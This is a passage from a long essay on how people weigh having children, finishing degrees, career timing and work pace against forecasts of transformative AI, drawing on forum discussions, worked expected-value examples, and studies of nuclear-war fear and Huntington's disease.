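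In *Personal AI Planning*, Kaufman suggested that the forecast might lead people to "either hold off on having kids or have them earlier than otherwise". He would ask how much of the wish for a child depends on things decades away, such as seeing them grow up or having grandchildren. Someone who mainly wants grandchildren should lower the scores in the ten-year column, while someone who loves babies should raise them. He would also consider how he would feel if he never became a parent.

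His other considerations mostly concern futures in which technology improves. Parents who wait a few years might be able to give their children some advantages through embryo selection, or a lot through genome editing, and money might be less of a constraint. Better medicine might also remove the biological deadline, in which case the 80% in the example would return to 100%. But if AI progress stalls, anyone who relied on this will be five years older and have only today's fertility treatment. Freezing eggs, as Aella did, partly protects against this.

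In *Is the AI timeline too short to have children?*, one participant gave a practical reason to start early: rapid changes in AI may demand a lot of the parents' attention, and they will have more to spare if their children are older by then. A MIRI employee in the same discussion had one of the gloomier forecasts and was expecting a baby that year. The employee still saw a sound argument for waiting for people who put a lot of weight on disaster within two years, since they may not want to spend those years pregnant or caring for an infant.

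The scores for the early years may be too low. One mother in *Would you have a baby in 2024?* had assumed that a child wouldn't be worth having if the world ended within a few years. A month after the birth, she suddenly felt it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. She was expecting her second child when she wrote this. If the first two years were as good for her as the later ones, having a child now would be the best choice in every column.

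A much larger study, Kearney, Wilson and Barson's *Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities* (2026), found a similar difference between people with and without children. It asked nearly 8,000 American adults to judge the lives of imaginary people. Never-married adults aged 25 to 34 without children thought a good relationship, a good career, money and a home each did much more for life satisfaction than children did. They thought children made life worse for someone without a fulfilling relationship. Parents who had been married rated children positively. Parenthood may have changed their minds, or people who already valued children may have been more likely to have them, and the survey doesn't show which. A childless person should therefore be unsure of their own scores, but shouldn't simply replace them with a parent's.

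Dread can also lower the scores. One participant expected parents to suffer much more anguish if they thought their child would die too. A new parent who responded to Wise's essay hadn't expected it to feel so heavy to want a good world for a daughter and be unable to ensure it. If dread makes each year worse by 1, a child born now scores −7 if catastrophe comes in three years, and zero if it comes in ten. Some people can reduce this dread. One parent advised the distressed questioner to step back from online communities, where people can pick up each other's fear. Someone whose dread persists should count it against having children, and may want help with it before deciding whether to have them.

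None of this is a reason for someone who doesn't want children to have them. *Most Americans who aren't having children don't want to* (Cohen, 2026) reports that in a 2024 Pew survey, personal preference was the main reason people gave for not having children, ahead of fears about the environment. Someone who doesn't want children might mention AI when relatives ask, but would probably have made the same choice without it.

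### Parents who work on the risk

For people trying to prevent a catastrophe, a baby also takes up time they could spend on that work. In the discussion *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, a participant said that they and their spouse had put off a second child indefinitely after the participant's timeline shortened sharply in 2020. Both really wanted the child and could have had one by the time of the discussion. The participant was also spending two-thirds of their time in another city for work, away from their spouse and child, and would probably have settled down with them if the timeline were still 30 years, as it was in 2019.

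An answer in *Is the AI timeline too short to have children?* gives the same reason with numbers. The writer's probability that AI would arrive by 2040 had risen from 30% to over 70%, and a second child would have interfered with work on the risk. Both accounts describe the delay as a painful sacrifice. The first couple's decision also shows what people can lose by waiting if the world doesn't end soon, since a child born in 2021 would have turned five in 2026. Their decision may still have been right if the work was valuable enough, but nobody outside the family can judge that.

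Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, debated whether people who care about existential risk should have children. The organisers didn't record the debate, but *Anna and Oliver discuss Children and X-Risk* summarises their positions. Habryka thought that reducing the risk would take very ambitious plans, and that people tend to stop attempting ambitious things and become less free to change plans once they have children. Salamon thought that much of what people call work on AI risk is "fake", because they are really trying to calm their fears or feel important. She suspected that nearly everyone has a basic desire for children, and that most people who act on it have a better chance of doing something real.

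Participants found little data that could settle the matter. One listed highly successful parents, including Demis Hassabis and Bill Gates, and added that two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, had children before they made their biggest contributions. Another replied that about 85% of all people have children and that roughly half of the rest are childless involuntarily, because of fertility problems or other reasons. A list of successful people would therefore consist mostly of parents even if having children made success less likely.

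The evidence on the other side was also weak. In one collection of scientists' biographies, about 27% of the scientists were unmarried, compared with around 15% of the population. The participant who reported this used marriage as a stand-in for parenthood, and guessed that having children reduces a woman's chance of a major achievement by at least 40%, with a smaller and less certain effect for men. But people obsessed with their work may be both more likely to achieve something and less likely to want children. Someone suggested comparing parents with people who wanted children and couldn't have them, which would be a much better test, but nobody in the discussion had such a study.

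The difference between men and women is easier to explain, because many famous fathers had wives who did most of the childcare. The crop scientist Norman Borlaug, for example, travelled the world while his wife looked after their children. When both partners in a couple work on AI safety, they can't both leave most of the childcare to the other.

Mowshowitz thinks the argument from work applies to a very small number of people, and told his readers they were not among them. He pointed out that people can do only so much creative work in a day, so an hour with a child doesn't always replace an hour of useful research. Habryka's case is stronger for the few exceptions if timelines are short. If the critical years are 2027 to 2030, a baby born in early 2027 will need the most care when the parent's work matters most. If they come in the 2040s, the child will be a teenager or an adult.

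Some parents hope their children will help with AI research, and one participant called children a long-term investment in it. This makes little sense if the timeline is ten years, because the child will still be in primary school. Even with a longer timeline, it is an odd way to recruit researchers, since the parents could teach interested adult students.

In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Wise accepts that some people will make room for a family even if their work suffers somewhat, and that others care more about the work. She is sceptical that parenthood makes people more productive, especially mothers. But she thinks it would be corrosive if people in a field treated childlessness as proof of dedication. Her compromise is to spend a lot on childcare, which not everyone can afford.

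### Raising the children they have

Wise sometimes feels that parents today are like parents in 1750 who trained their children as blacksmiths when factories were coming. But in 1750 it would have been too early to stop teaching the trade, because factories took a long time to replace it. She doesn't want to leave her children unprepared for a fairly normal future because she wrongly expected a strange one.

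She has therefore changed little apart from more hugs and more travel. Her children go to the local public school, partly because the pandemic convinced her that they wouldn't be happier at home. For her family, school is thus a precaution with little downside, even if its lessons turn out to be useless. A friend suggested not building a child's self-image around a career, an adjustment that would do little harm in any future.

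Parents disagree more about whether to let children use AI. Some parents Wise knows encourage their children to play with it so that they will be comfortable with it later. Wise thinks the risk of a child getting into a strange state of mind or falling in love with a chatbot currently outweighs this benefit, though she expects it may become impossible to keep children away from AI.

She and her husband don't say much to their children about extinction. One daughter became interested in it after learning about the dinosaurs, and used to look out the window for asteroids. The children know a little about AI risk but worry more about climate change and pandas losing their habitat. Mowshowitz wouldn't hide the danger from his children either, but he sees no use in stressing that they may not grow up, since it would distress them and they could do nothing about it.

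A forecast should probably matter most for children whose parents put them through years of misery for a distant reward. *My kids won't be workers* describes Indian schools that drill pupils relentlessly for entrance exams, often from before puberty, and its writer doesn't want such a childhood for any child. If AI takes the jobs those exams lead to, the pupils will have given up much of their childhood for nothing. But to many poor families, the exams look like the only way out of poverty, and if AI doesn't take those jobs, a child who stopped studying may have lost that chance.

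## How should they plan study, career and effort?

Students pay for a degree first and collect most of the benefit later, much as savers do with a pension. If AI replaces graduates or kills everyone in the meantime, they lose what they paid. Savers can limit that loss by contributing a fifth less, but students can't cut back in the same way because completing four-fifths of a degree usually earns no degree.

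For a student who is thinking only about money, the time left on the course matters as much as the forecast. Suppose a three-year course costs £35,000 a year in fees and lost wages, and graduates earn £15,000 a year more as a result. Ignoring interest and tax, someone who starts in January 2027 won't recover the £105,000 until early 2037. Someone with one year left then has already spent £70,000 and can't get it back by leaving. Finishing costs another £35,000, which they will recover by spring 2030. So a person who expects AI to replace graduates in early 2032 shouldn't start the course for the money, but should finish it if they have only a year left.

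Some students talk about leaving university because they want to help prevent a catastrophe and worry that they will graduate too late, not because of their earnings. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, an August 2026 essay by someone who has helped organise university groups, describes people who run their university's AI safety group as a full-time job and do the bare minimum to stay enrolled, and others who drop out. The essay gives no figures for how many do either. The writer points out that a parent can think the risk from AI is real and still think their child is crazy for dropping out. The parent may well be right about both, because the size of the risk doesn't show how much a 19-year-old could do about it this year.

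### Sprint or invest

In March 2026, a first-year student who thought the world of 2031 might be unrecognisable published a calculation for people in this position. It compares two paths. A student who sprints learns machine learning full time and tries to contribute to AI alignment as soon as possible. A student who invests stays at university, builds foundations and perhaps helps the field to grow. The scores are units of good done:

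| Path | Short timeline | Medium timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 |
| Invest | 0 | 50 |

If the two timelines are equally likely, sprinting scores 3.5 and investing scores 25. Even if the short timeline has an 80% chance, investing scores 10 and sprinting only 4.4. Sprinting is better only if the chance of a short timeline, p, satisfies 5p + 2(1 − p) > 50(1 − p), which requires p to be above 48/53, or about 91%. The student thought that anyone that confident about something this uncertain should be concerned.

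The student also said that the numbers were made up and that readers should try their own. Different numbers can reverse the answer. The table below keeps the scores for the timelines where each option does badly (2 for sprinting and 0 for investing) and changes the other two.

| Sprint, if the timeline is short | Invest, if the timeline is medium | Chance of a short timeline above which sprinting wins |
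|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 91% |
| 20 | 50 | 71% |
| 5 | 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 10 | 29% |

With the scores in the bottom row and even odds, sprinting wins by 11 to 5. The original result depends heavily on the score of 50, which implies that someone who stays at university will eventually do 25 times as much good as someone who leaves. That is plausible if the student starts a successful organisation while enrolled, but hard to believe if they only earn a degree.

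The 5 may also be too generous, because a student who leaves still has to find something useful to do. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, has recently accepted only 4 to 7% of applicants, according to figures collected by a member of the effective altruism community. MATS found that of 18 people in one group who completed the programme and an extension, six were doing independent research and three were unemployed five months later. A student without a job offer or a funded place should probably enter a much lower number.

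The calculation also leaves out the option of returning. Many universities allow a leave of absence, so a student might sprint for a year and return if AI hadn't transformed the world. Suppose this scores 4 on a short timeline, because the student stops a little early, and 45 on a medium one, because they graduate a year late. At an 80% chance of a short timeline, the leave scores 12.2, against 10 for staying and 4.4 for leaving permanently. It beats staying whenever the chance of a short timeline is above 56%, and it beats leaving permanently up to about 98%. A student tempted to drop out should therefore ask about a leave of absence first, and check whether their place and funding would be kept.

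### Work that takes five years

The same question comes up later in a career for anyone considering a project that takes years to have an effect. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, gives the example of a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the planning, writing, wait for the publisher and a year or more for readers to act on it. After his earlier book on existential risk, he believed there was no longer time to write another, but he now thinks he was wrong. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a new book would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

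Let p be the chance that transformative AI arrives before a slow project produces results. The slow project is better than a quick one if it would do more than 1/(1 − p) times as much good when it succeeds in time. It must do more than 1.25 times as much good if p is 20%, which is Ord's estimate, twice as much if p is 50%, and five times as much if p is 80%. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time.

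His 80% is a little too high for a book, though, because it assumes that all the value arrives in year five. Readers may keep discovering the book and changing careers because of it for another decade. Suppose half of its value arrives only in year ten, and the chance of transformative AI by then is 40%. The book would then keep 70% of its value. That loss is still modest and would rarely be decisive for someone with Ord's timeline.

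The leading comment on Ord's essay agreed with much of it but argued that most people should focus on short timelines. The commenter gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. But the argument depended mainly on leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be right. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each person's contribution counts for more. It is also easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's. The commenter also thought the danger was greater on short timelines, so there was more of it to prevent.

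The commenter also thought that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines often comes too late if AI arrives sooner. A safety test written for 2027 may still help in 2035, but a doctoral thesis due in 2031 won't help in 2028. Delaney similarly argues in *What timelines to act on* that people who prepared for a short timeline will have time to make new plans if it turns out to be long. He notes an exception for work such as building a community, which takes many years and can't be rushed at the end.

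Wiblin (2026) interviewed Ord in July about this disagreement. Ord accepted that work on short timelines has special advantages, but rejected the blanket advice to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two. He wants people to specialise, so that some prepare for AI next year and others for AI after 2040. This is good advice for a community, but it doesn't tell an individual which group to join.

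### How much leverage does a short timeline have?

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare three possible dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They distinguish two ways of doing good. People can make it less likely that AI takes over, or they can improve what happens if it doesn't, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power.

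Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future it saves will be a good one. So MacAskill and Taylor multiply the reduction in risk by the value of the future without a takeover, and each estimated how that value depends on the date of the AI transition. They expect a rushed transition in 2027 to carry a higher risk of extreme concentration of power, and a late one to give authoritarian governments more influence. Both estimates are highest for a transition in 2035, when the future is about 30% more valuable than with a 2027 transition on Taylor's figures and 50% more on MacAskill's.

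Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline to do as much good. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage this. Donors probably can't, because new organisations take time to hire people and spend large sums well. For people who want to improve the future without a takeover, they tentatively favour timelines of ten years or more. (All of this is separate from how likely each timeline is, which people still have to multiply in.)

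These figures are very uncertain. MacAskill and Taylor call the work a rough note and say that estimates made on a different day could easily have put the most valuable future on the short timeline. Their estimates of the future's value also differ by a factor of three to five, although the ratios between dates are closer. The method is more useful than the numbers because it shows why two people with the same timeline can reasonably make different plans. An experienced researcher can do a lot in 2027, but a school pupil can do almost nothing until later. Delaney therefore advises pupils to concentrate on longer timelines, even though he thinks the community as a whole should lean towards shorter ones.

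Delaney's reasons also show that a higher doom estimate doesn't always favour hurrying. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may see most of the danger in AI arriving unusually early, and should then focus their work on that case. If they think catastrophe is very likely, they may believe that people can prevent it only if AI takes a long time to arrive, so preparing for a long timeline would give their work the best chance of helping.

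### A master's degree, with and without leverage

A policy worker who had taken a four-year leave from a master's degree worked through an example of how leverage could change the decision to do a master's degree. In the example, a person studies from January 2027 to December 2028 and does nothing else useful in that time. The degree then makes them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, after which it makes no difference.

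If transformative AI is assumed to arrive on a single date, the end of 2033, the choice is a tie, because the person has either seven years of work without the degree or five years with it, each worth 1.4 times as much. But important decisions about AI will be spread over many years, before and after any particular milestone. The policy worker therefore took rough estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of each period's share of the total importance and multiplied them by guesses about leverage.

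| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 15% | × 3 | 44% |
| 2029–32 | 25% | × 1 | 24% |
| 2033–36 | 20% | × 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | × 1/3 | 13% |

If someone who skips the degree has an impact of 100, then before weighting, the student misses decisions worth 15 but gains 40% on decisions worth 45, which adds 18. Their total is 103, so the degree is slightly worthwhile. After weighting, they miss 44 and gain only about 17, for a total of about 73. The policy worker compared this to a fire, where it is better to arrive at once with a weaker hose.

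The result is sensitive to the leverage figures, which came from answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey. The policy worker admitted that they could be totally wrong. If everything else stays the same, the degree stops being worthwhile if work in 2027 and 2028 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following years. With a multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double the person's effectiveness to be worth taking. A student who could keep up 60% of their normal work during the course would also break even, so a part-time degree may be better than either option in the example.

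All these arguments date from before the AI advances of late 2026. The November forecast by Kokotajlo's team makes a short timeline more likely than most of these writers assumed, but less time remains to act on it. MacAskill and Taylor's 2027 scenario left nearly two years for useful work in January, but little more than one by December. Someone who already works on AI safety can use that year, whereas a first-year student would spend most of it learning. If the student's sprint would now score 1 on a short timeline instead of 5, they would need to be 98% confident in that timeline to justify leaving, up from 91%. The news is therefore a stronger reason for experienced people to postpone a master's degree than for beginners to abandon a first degree.

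### How hard to work

People who decide to work on the problem now still have to decide how hard to work. In an invented example, a sprinter produces 1.3 units of work a year but has a 25% chance of dropping out for good at the end of each year. A steady worker produces 1.0 and has a 5% chance of dropping out. Their expected totals depend on how long they have:

| Years available | Sprinter | Steady worker |
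|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 3.01 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.55 | 3.71 |
| 5 | 3.97 | 4.52 |
| 10 | 4.91 | 8.03 |
| 20 | 5.18 | 12.83 |

The sprinter is ahead of the steady worker for three years and then falls behind. Nobody knows how many years are left, so a worker should average the results over all the arrival dates they consider possible, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that AI arrives in two years, 20% in five, 30% in ten and 20% in twenty. The steady worker's average output is then 6.5 and the sprinter's is 4.0. The steady pace does better even though this person thinks AI is as likely to arrive in two years as in ten, because the sprinter's small lead at two years is outweighed by much larger losses if AI takes longer.

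If the timeline were either two years or ten, sprinting would be better only if the chance of two years were above 91%. (This matches the student's threshold by coincidence.) If work on the two-year timeline had three times the leverage, the threshold would fall to 76%, which is still a very confident forecast.

People can slow down later, but that doesn't undo the damage from sprinting. Someone who plans to sprint for two years and then work at the steady pace has a 44% chance of dropping out by the start of the third year, compared with 10% for the steady worker. Their expected total after three years is 2.84, just below the steady worker's 2.85, and the gap widens after that.

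It makes more sense to work steadily first and sprint at the end, when burning out does little harm. One participant in an online discussion of AI timelines recommended this, and added that a few people should sprint all the time in case the end comes early. But it is hard to recognise the end in time, and someone who waits for certainty may never sprint. By the table's figures, though, a person who fails to recognise a two-year deadline would get only about a seventh less done than they could have.

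### Do longer hours produce more?

The example uses 1.3 on the assumption that a sprinter gets 30% more done. The best-known evidence on very long hours comes from British munitions factories in the First World War, where many people worked more than 60 hours a week and some more than 90. In *The Productivity of Working Hours*, Pencavel (2014) reanalysed records that government investigators had collected on four groups of workers, most of them women. The records contain 122 weekly observations, in which average hours ranged from 24 to 72.5.

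Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. People who worked 70 hours produced about as much as people who worked 56. For a given number of hours, output was about 10% lower in weeks when people worked on Sunday. Pencavel estimates that a worker produced slightly more in 48 hours spread over six days than in 70 hours over seven.

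If each extra hour after the 49th adds steadily less until the 63rd adds nothing, a 63-hour week produces only about 14% more than a 49-hour one. With 1.14 instead of 1.3 in the pace example, the sprinter stays ahead for two years instead of three, and leads by only 2.00 to 1.95 at the end of the second year.

But shaping metal parts for shells is very different from designing safety tests or drafting a law. Pencavel also warns that there are few observations and that wartime may have affected how people worked. Workers may have pushed through tiredness for the war effort, and those who fell ill dropped out of the records, so the figures could understate the harm of long hours. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, Pencavel (2016) returned to the munition workers with the hypothesis that a long week also lowers output in the following weeks, because people don't have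 time to recover. If so, measuring output one week at a time makes a sprint look more productive than it is.

Evidence from a modern workplace suggests a much smaller effect at ordinary hours. *Working hours and productivity* (Collewet and Sauermann, 2017) followed staff at a Dutch call centre whose hours varied from day to day because a central office set their shifts. When a shift was 1% longer, an employee handled 0.9% more calls, according to IZA's *Do longer working hours decrease performance?* (2017), and the quality of service may even have risen slightly. Most of the staff worked part time, so the result is weak evidence about a 60-hour week, but it suggests that someone working 30 hours could add another five without losing much to tiredness.

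In the same online discussion, two people disagreed about whether this kind of research applies to them. One said that people become less effective after 40 hours and that a 70-hour week is definitely too long. The other, who worked about 60 hours a week and had kept up similar schedules for much longer than a few months, wanted better evidence before accepting this. A third participant said they had never been able to just decide to work harder, because projects and other people's deadlines set their hours. They expected to work about as hard if their timeline became five years shorter or fifteen years longer. People in that position can mostly choose their pace only by choosing a different job.

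### Burnout and distress

The sprinter's 25% yearly chance of dropping out is also invented, and it matters more than the 1.3. Over ten years, a sprinter who produces 1.3 would beat the steady worker if that chance were below about 11%. MATS reports that around 80% of its alumni still work in AI safety, which would be surprising if a quarter of them gave up every year, unless most had joined recently. But people who completed such a selective programme may be unusually committed, and some may be moving between temporary positions.

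There is better evidence that the work is a strain. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, and his team surveyed people who work on AI, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. He discussed the survey in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez, 2026). Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, and most were aged 25 to 45.

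| Experience | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
| Some experience of burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Strain reduces effectiveness at least moderately | 52% |
| Has considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |

Very few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. The typical respondent was still functioning but reported six of the difficulties on Greenberg's team's list. People who were struggling may have been more likely to answer, and the figures don't separate AI from animal welfare. The 45% also measures how many considered leaving, not how many left, so it can't replace the 25% in the pace example.

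The survey doesn't show that thinking about extinction causes the distress. A reader compared it with surveys of young academics, including one in which 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Academics also face long hours, competition for status and short contracts, and few of them expect to die because of what they study. Another reader replied that AI safety has more money and should therefore have less of this stress. But many people in AI safety go from one fellowship of a few months to the next, and students should consider that insecurity before they leave university to join the field.

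Still, some of the strain probably comes from the forecast. Greenberg noted that therapists often ask anxious people to examine the evidence for their fears, which doesn't help someone who has already done so and concluded that the danger is real. He advised people to think about what constant alarm is for. It prepares the body for drastic action, and staying in that state for years harms both health and work. Even people who care only about their work need rest, as athletes training for the Olympics do.

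Working fewer hours may not be enough to prevent burnout. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes someone who spent the summer in the Bay Area and expected to reorganise their life around AI safety, but soon burned out and turned back towards a more ordinary career. The writer didn't think workload alone explained it. The person already found it hard to separate work from the rest of life, and their colleagues talked about AI over lunch, their housemates worked on AI, and the subject came up again on evenings out. A senior manager in the field suggested that people burn out even without working the longest hours, because there is always another reason to keep going when lives may depend on the work.

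If that is right, a person can work 45 hours a week and still face a risk of dropping out similar to the sprinter's. They may need friends who don't work on AI, or a home where nobody talks about it, more than they need a shorter day. This is also a reason for students to be careful about leaving university and moving across the country at the same time, because they may lose touch with most of the people who knew them before.

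### Valentine's proposal for 2028

People who stay alarmed for a long time also need a way to decide whether they still should be. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, written in mid-2025 by the LessWrong writer Valentine, suggested that if the situation in 2028 feels basically the same as it did in 2025, people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Valentine, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell an investment automatically if its price falls to a set level, which keeps investors from finding new reasons to hold on.

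Valentine accepted that the danger from AI could be real, but worried that some people's dread comes from older emotional pain, which makes every year seem worse than the last whatever happens in the world. Those people would always conclude that AI was about to arrive. Valentine also thought that people worried about AI had spent two decades trying to frighten others into action. This makes sense in a burning house, but if the house is sinking slowly into quicksand, the people inside will still be in danger years later, and exhausted as well.

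In the leading reply, a commenter objected that the proposal misread people's predictions. Most people the commenter knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. The commenter said that *AI 2027* was unusually aggressive and that about 80% of the predictions on record would be consistent with an uneventful 2028. Valentine admitted not knowing this, having mostly heard people worry about the next few years. Another participant added that a quiet 2028 would be some evidence that AI will take longer, but hardly any evidence that it will be safe when it arrives.

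Under some forecasts, a quiet start even makes the next few years more dangerous. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gave expert-level AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and a 35% chance of arriving during the next. If the current term ends without it and he learns nothing else, his chance for the next term should rise to 49% (35% divided by the remaining 72%). Under this forecast, someone who relaxed in 2028 because nothing had happened would do so just before the four years in which expert-level AI was most likely to arrive. In practice, Kokotajlo would also learn from how fast AI had improved. If it had barely improved for three years, he should suspect that his model was wrong and move the remaining probability later.

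Valentine's condition now looks unlikely to be met, at least for what AI can do. In 2025, one participant said they would become somewhat less confident in the current approach to AI if it hadn't produced a groundbreaking scientific paper by 2027. By July 2026, when Wiblin interviewed Ord, AI had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a result Ord considered impressive. Kokotajlo's team has since moved its dates earlier. But Valentine also asked whether people's fear matches the evidence, and faster progress doesn't settle that, because a person can be right that AI is improving quickly and still be too frightened to think or work well.

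A review date is more useful for one person's plans than for a whole community, because one person can tie it to their own forecast. Someone who has left a career because they expect AI to automate research by 2029 could write down what they expect to see by the end of 2027, and what they will do if they don't see it. A student on a leave of absence already has a deadline, because they have to tell the university by a certain date whether they are coming back.

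## How do people behave when they expect an early end?

Long before people worried about AI, they had other reasons to doubt that they would live to collect a pension. During the Cold War, many Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. Other people know they may have inherited a disease that will kill them early. Economists have studied both groups to see whether people who expect shorter lives save less or spend fewer years in education.

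### The strategists who skipped their pensions

Zvi Mowshowitz has repeated a story that the nuclear strategists at RAND, a think tank with close ties to the Pentagon, did not pay into their pensions. He gave no source.

The story is true of at least one of them, Daniel Ellsberg, who went to work at RAND in the late 1950s and later leaked the Pentagon Papers. Bunk's *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers He Didn’t Get to* draws on Ellsberg's book *The Doomsday Machine*, in which he recalls that he and his colleagues thought they were "working to save the world". He thought success so unlikely that he didn't pay into RAND's "extremely generous" retirement plan.

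Other strategists may have done the same, but Ellsberg's choice doesn't show how many. He also had access to information that very few Americans had about how the United States controlled its nuclear weapons, and the better he understood it, the more danger he felt.

Ellsberg died in 2023 at 92, so he could have drawn the pension for decades. If RAND added money to what its staff paid in, he also gave up part of his pay, as Americans do today when they refuse an employer's matching contributions.

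### Fear of nuclear war and saving

The economist Joel Slemrod studied whether the same fear affected how much the whole country saved. He expected a greater threat of nuclear war to make people plan for a shorter future and be less willing to put off spending. In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1982) measured the threat with the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moves closer to midnight when its experts think the danger has grown. All his tests pointed to a large and statistically significant effect on private saving, but he did not consider them conclusive. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) tried several measures of the threat, adding each to a standard equation for estimating saving.

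He was right to be cautious. The clock first appeared in 1947 and had moved only ten times by the end of 1981, so there were few changes to study. Other things changed at the same time. When international tension is high, governments often spend more on weapons and may raise taxes, which can also affect saving. The clock reflects the views of a few experts, and most savers may not have noticed when it moved.

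Comparing individuals avoids some of these problems. At the end of 1983, Gallup polls found that 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war in the next ten years at 50% or higher. By 1989, only 29% did. Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from April and October 1990 to see whether people who still feared nuclear war saved less.

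Russett and Slemrod found that people who were more afraid of nuclear war were more likely to be running down their savings than adding to them. More fearful people also tended to report smaller increases in saving and less ambitious plans to save. The link remained after the researchers allowed for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

The link between fear of war and lower saving still may not be causal. Someone who has just lost a job may run down their savings and also see the world as more dangerous. Someone who has never liked saving may use the risk of war as an excuse. Statistical controls can remove such differences only if the survey measures them well. The timing also makes the cause harder to identify, because Iraq invaded Kuwait and the US economy went into recession between the two surveys, so people heard bad news about war and money together.

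National figures give another reason to doubt that fear of war reduces saving. Americans became much less afraid of war between 1983 and 1989, but their personal saving rate fell. Easier credit or rising share prices may have hidden the effect of lower fear, but if fear mattered as much as Slemrod's early tests suggested, that effect should have been easier to see.

Some effect on saving would be unsurprising, since under the saving rule a person with a 50% chance of survival saves 33 or 44 out of 100 instead of 50. Most people who thought a world war was 50% likely probably put their own chance of survival above 50%, because they might live through the war, so they had reason to cut their saving by less.

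### People at risk of Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease allows a better test of cause and effect, because inheriting it is a matter of chance. Anyone with one affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and everyone with the mutation eventually becomes ill unless they die of something else first. Symptoms, which include involuntary movements, impaired thinking and psychiatric problems, usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later.

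Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people who started with the same risk of Huntington's disease but differed in whether they had inherited the mutation. Those with the mutation completed less education and job training. The researchers estimated that college attendance falls roughly in proportion to life expectancy. For example, if 60% of people who expect to live to 80 go to college, about 54% of otherwise similar people who expect to live to 72 would go.

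This is what one would expect if a degree is worth less to people with fewer years to use it. It is stronger evidence than the nuclear studies provide, since people don't inherit a mutation because they are poor or impatient. But the illness might also make it harder to study, so a shorter expected life may not explain the whole difference.

Most people at risk of Huntington's disease choose not to find out whether they have the mutation that causes it, though a blood test introduced in 1993 can tell them with certainty. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2011) studied why so few people took the test, when the laboratory fee was only $200 to $300. They used records on 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada who hadn't taken the test when they enrolled. Participants answered questions and had a neurological examination about every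 nine months for up to ten years. The examiners didn't tell them the results. Over that period, about 7% of those who were uncertain took the test.

Oster and colleagues first compared participants who were sure they carried the mutation, because of a test or symptoms, with those who were sure they didn't. The two groups differed on five of eight life events. Known carriers were more than twice as likely to retire, and more likely to report major changes in their finances and recreation. They were also more likely to marry and to have a pregnancy, their own or their partner's. The groups did not clearly differ in divorce, new jobs or church activities.

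The pregnancy result is the opposite of what people do when they put off children because of AI. Oster and colleagues suggest that people with less time may marry and have children earlier than they otherwise would, which fits the argument that a short timeline can be a reason to hurry. But the study had few known carriers, and the researchers advise caution about these differences.

More surprisingly, people who remained uncertain behaved almost exactly like those who knew they were healthy. If they had adjusted their plans to the risk, they should have fallen somewhere between that group and those who knew they carried the mutation. For example, if learning they carry the mutation would lead an extra 20% of people to have a child, a 50% risk might lead an extra 10% to do so.

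Participants' behavior changed little as their risk of the disease rose. Even those whose symptoms indicated at least a 98% chance of having it did not differ significantly from known non-carriers in marriage, retirement or finances. There was some sign that this highest-risk group behaved more like known carriers, but only in pregnancy and recreation.

This is partly because people underestimated their risk. When an examiner was more than 99% confident that an untested person had the disease, that person put the chance at 52% on average, and 11% of them said there was no chance. But optimism doesn't explain everything, because someone who believes the chance is 52% still has good reason to plan differently from someone who believes it is zero.

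One person can sensibly change nothing at a 50% chance of extinction. The saver in the earlier example should keep paying into her pension until that chance passes 60%. But people's thresholds differ, so in a large group at least some should change their plans at 50%, and many more at 98%.

The study has several weaknesses. Two-thirds of the participants were women, most were well educated, and all had chosen to join a long study without taking the test. The highest-risk group may have been too small to reveal a moderate change in behaviour. The questionnaire asked about major financial changes but didn't record exactly what they were, so it can't show how much anyone saved.

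### Why people might plan for good news

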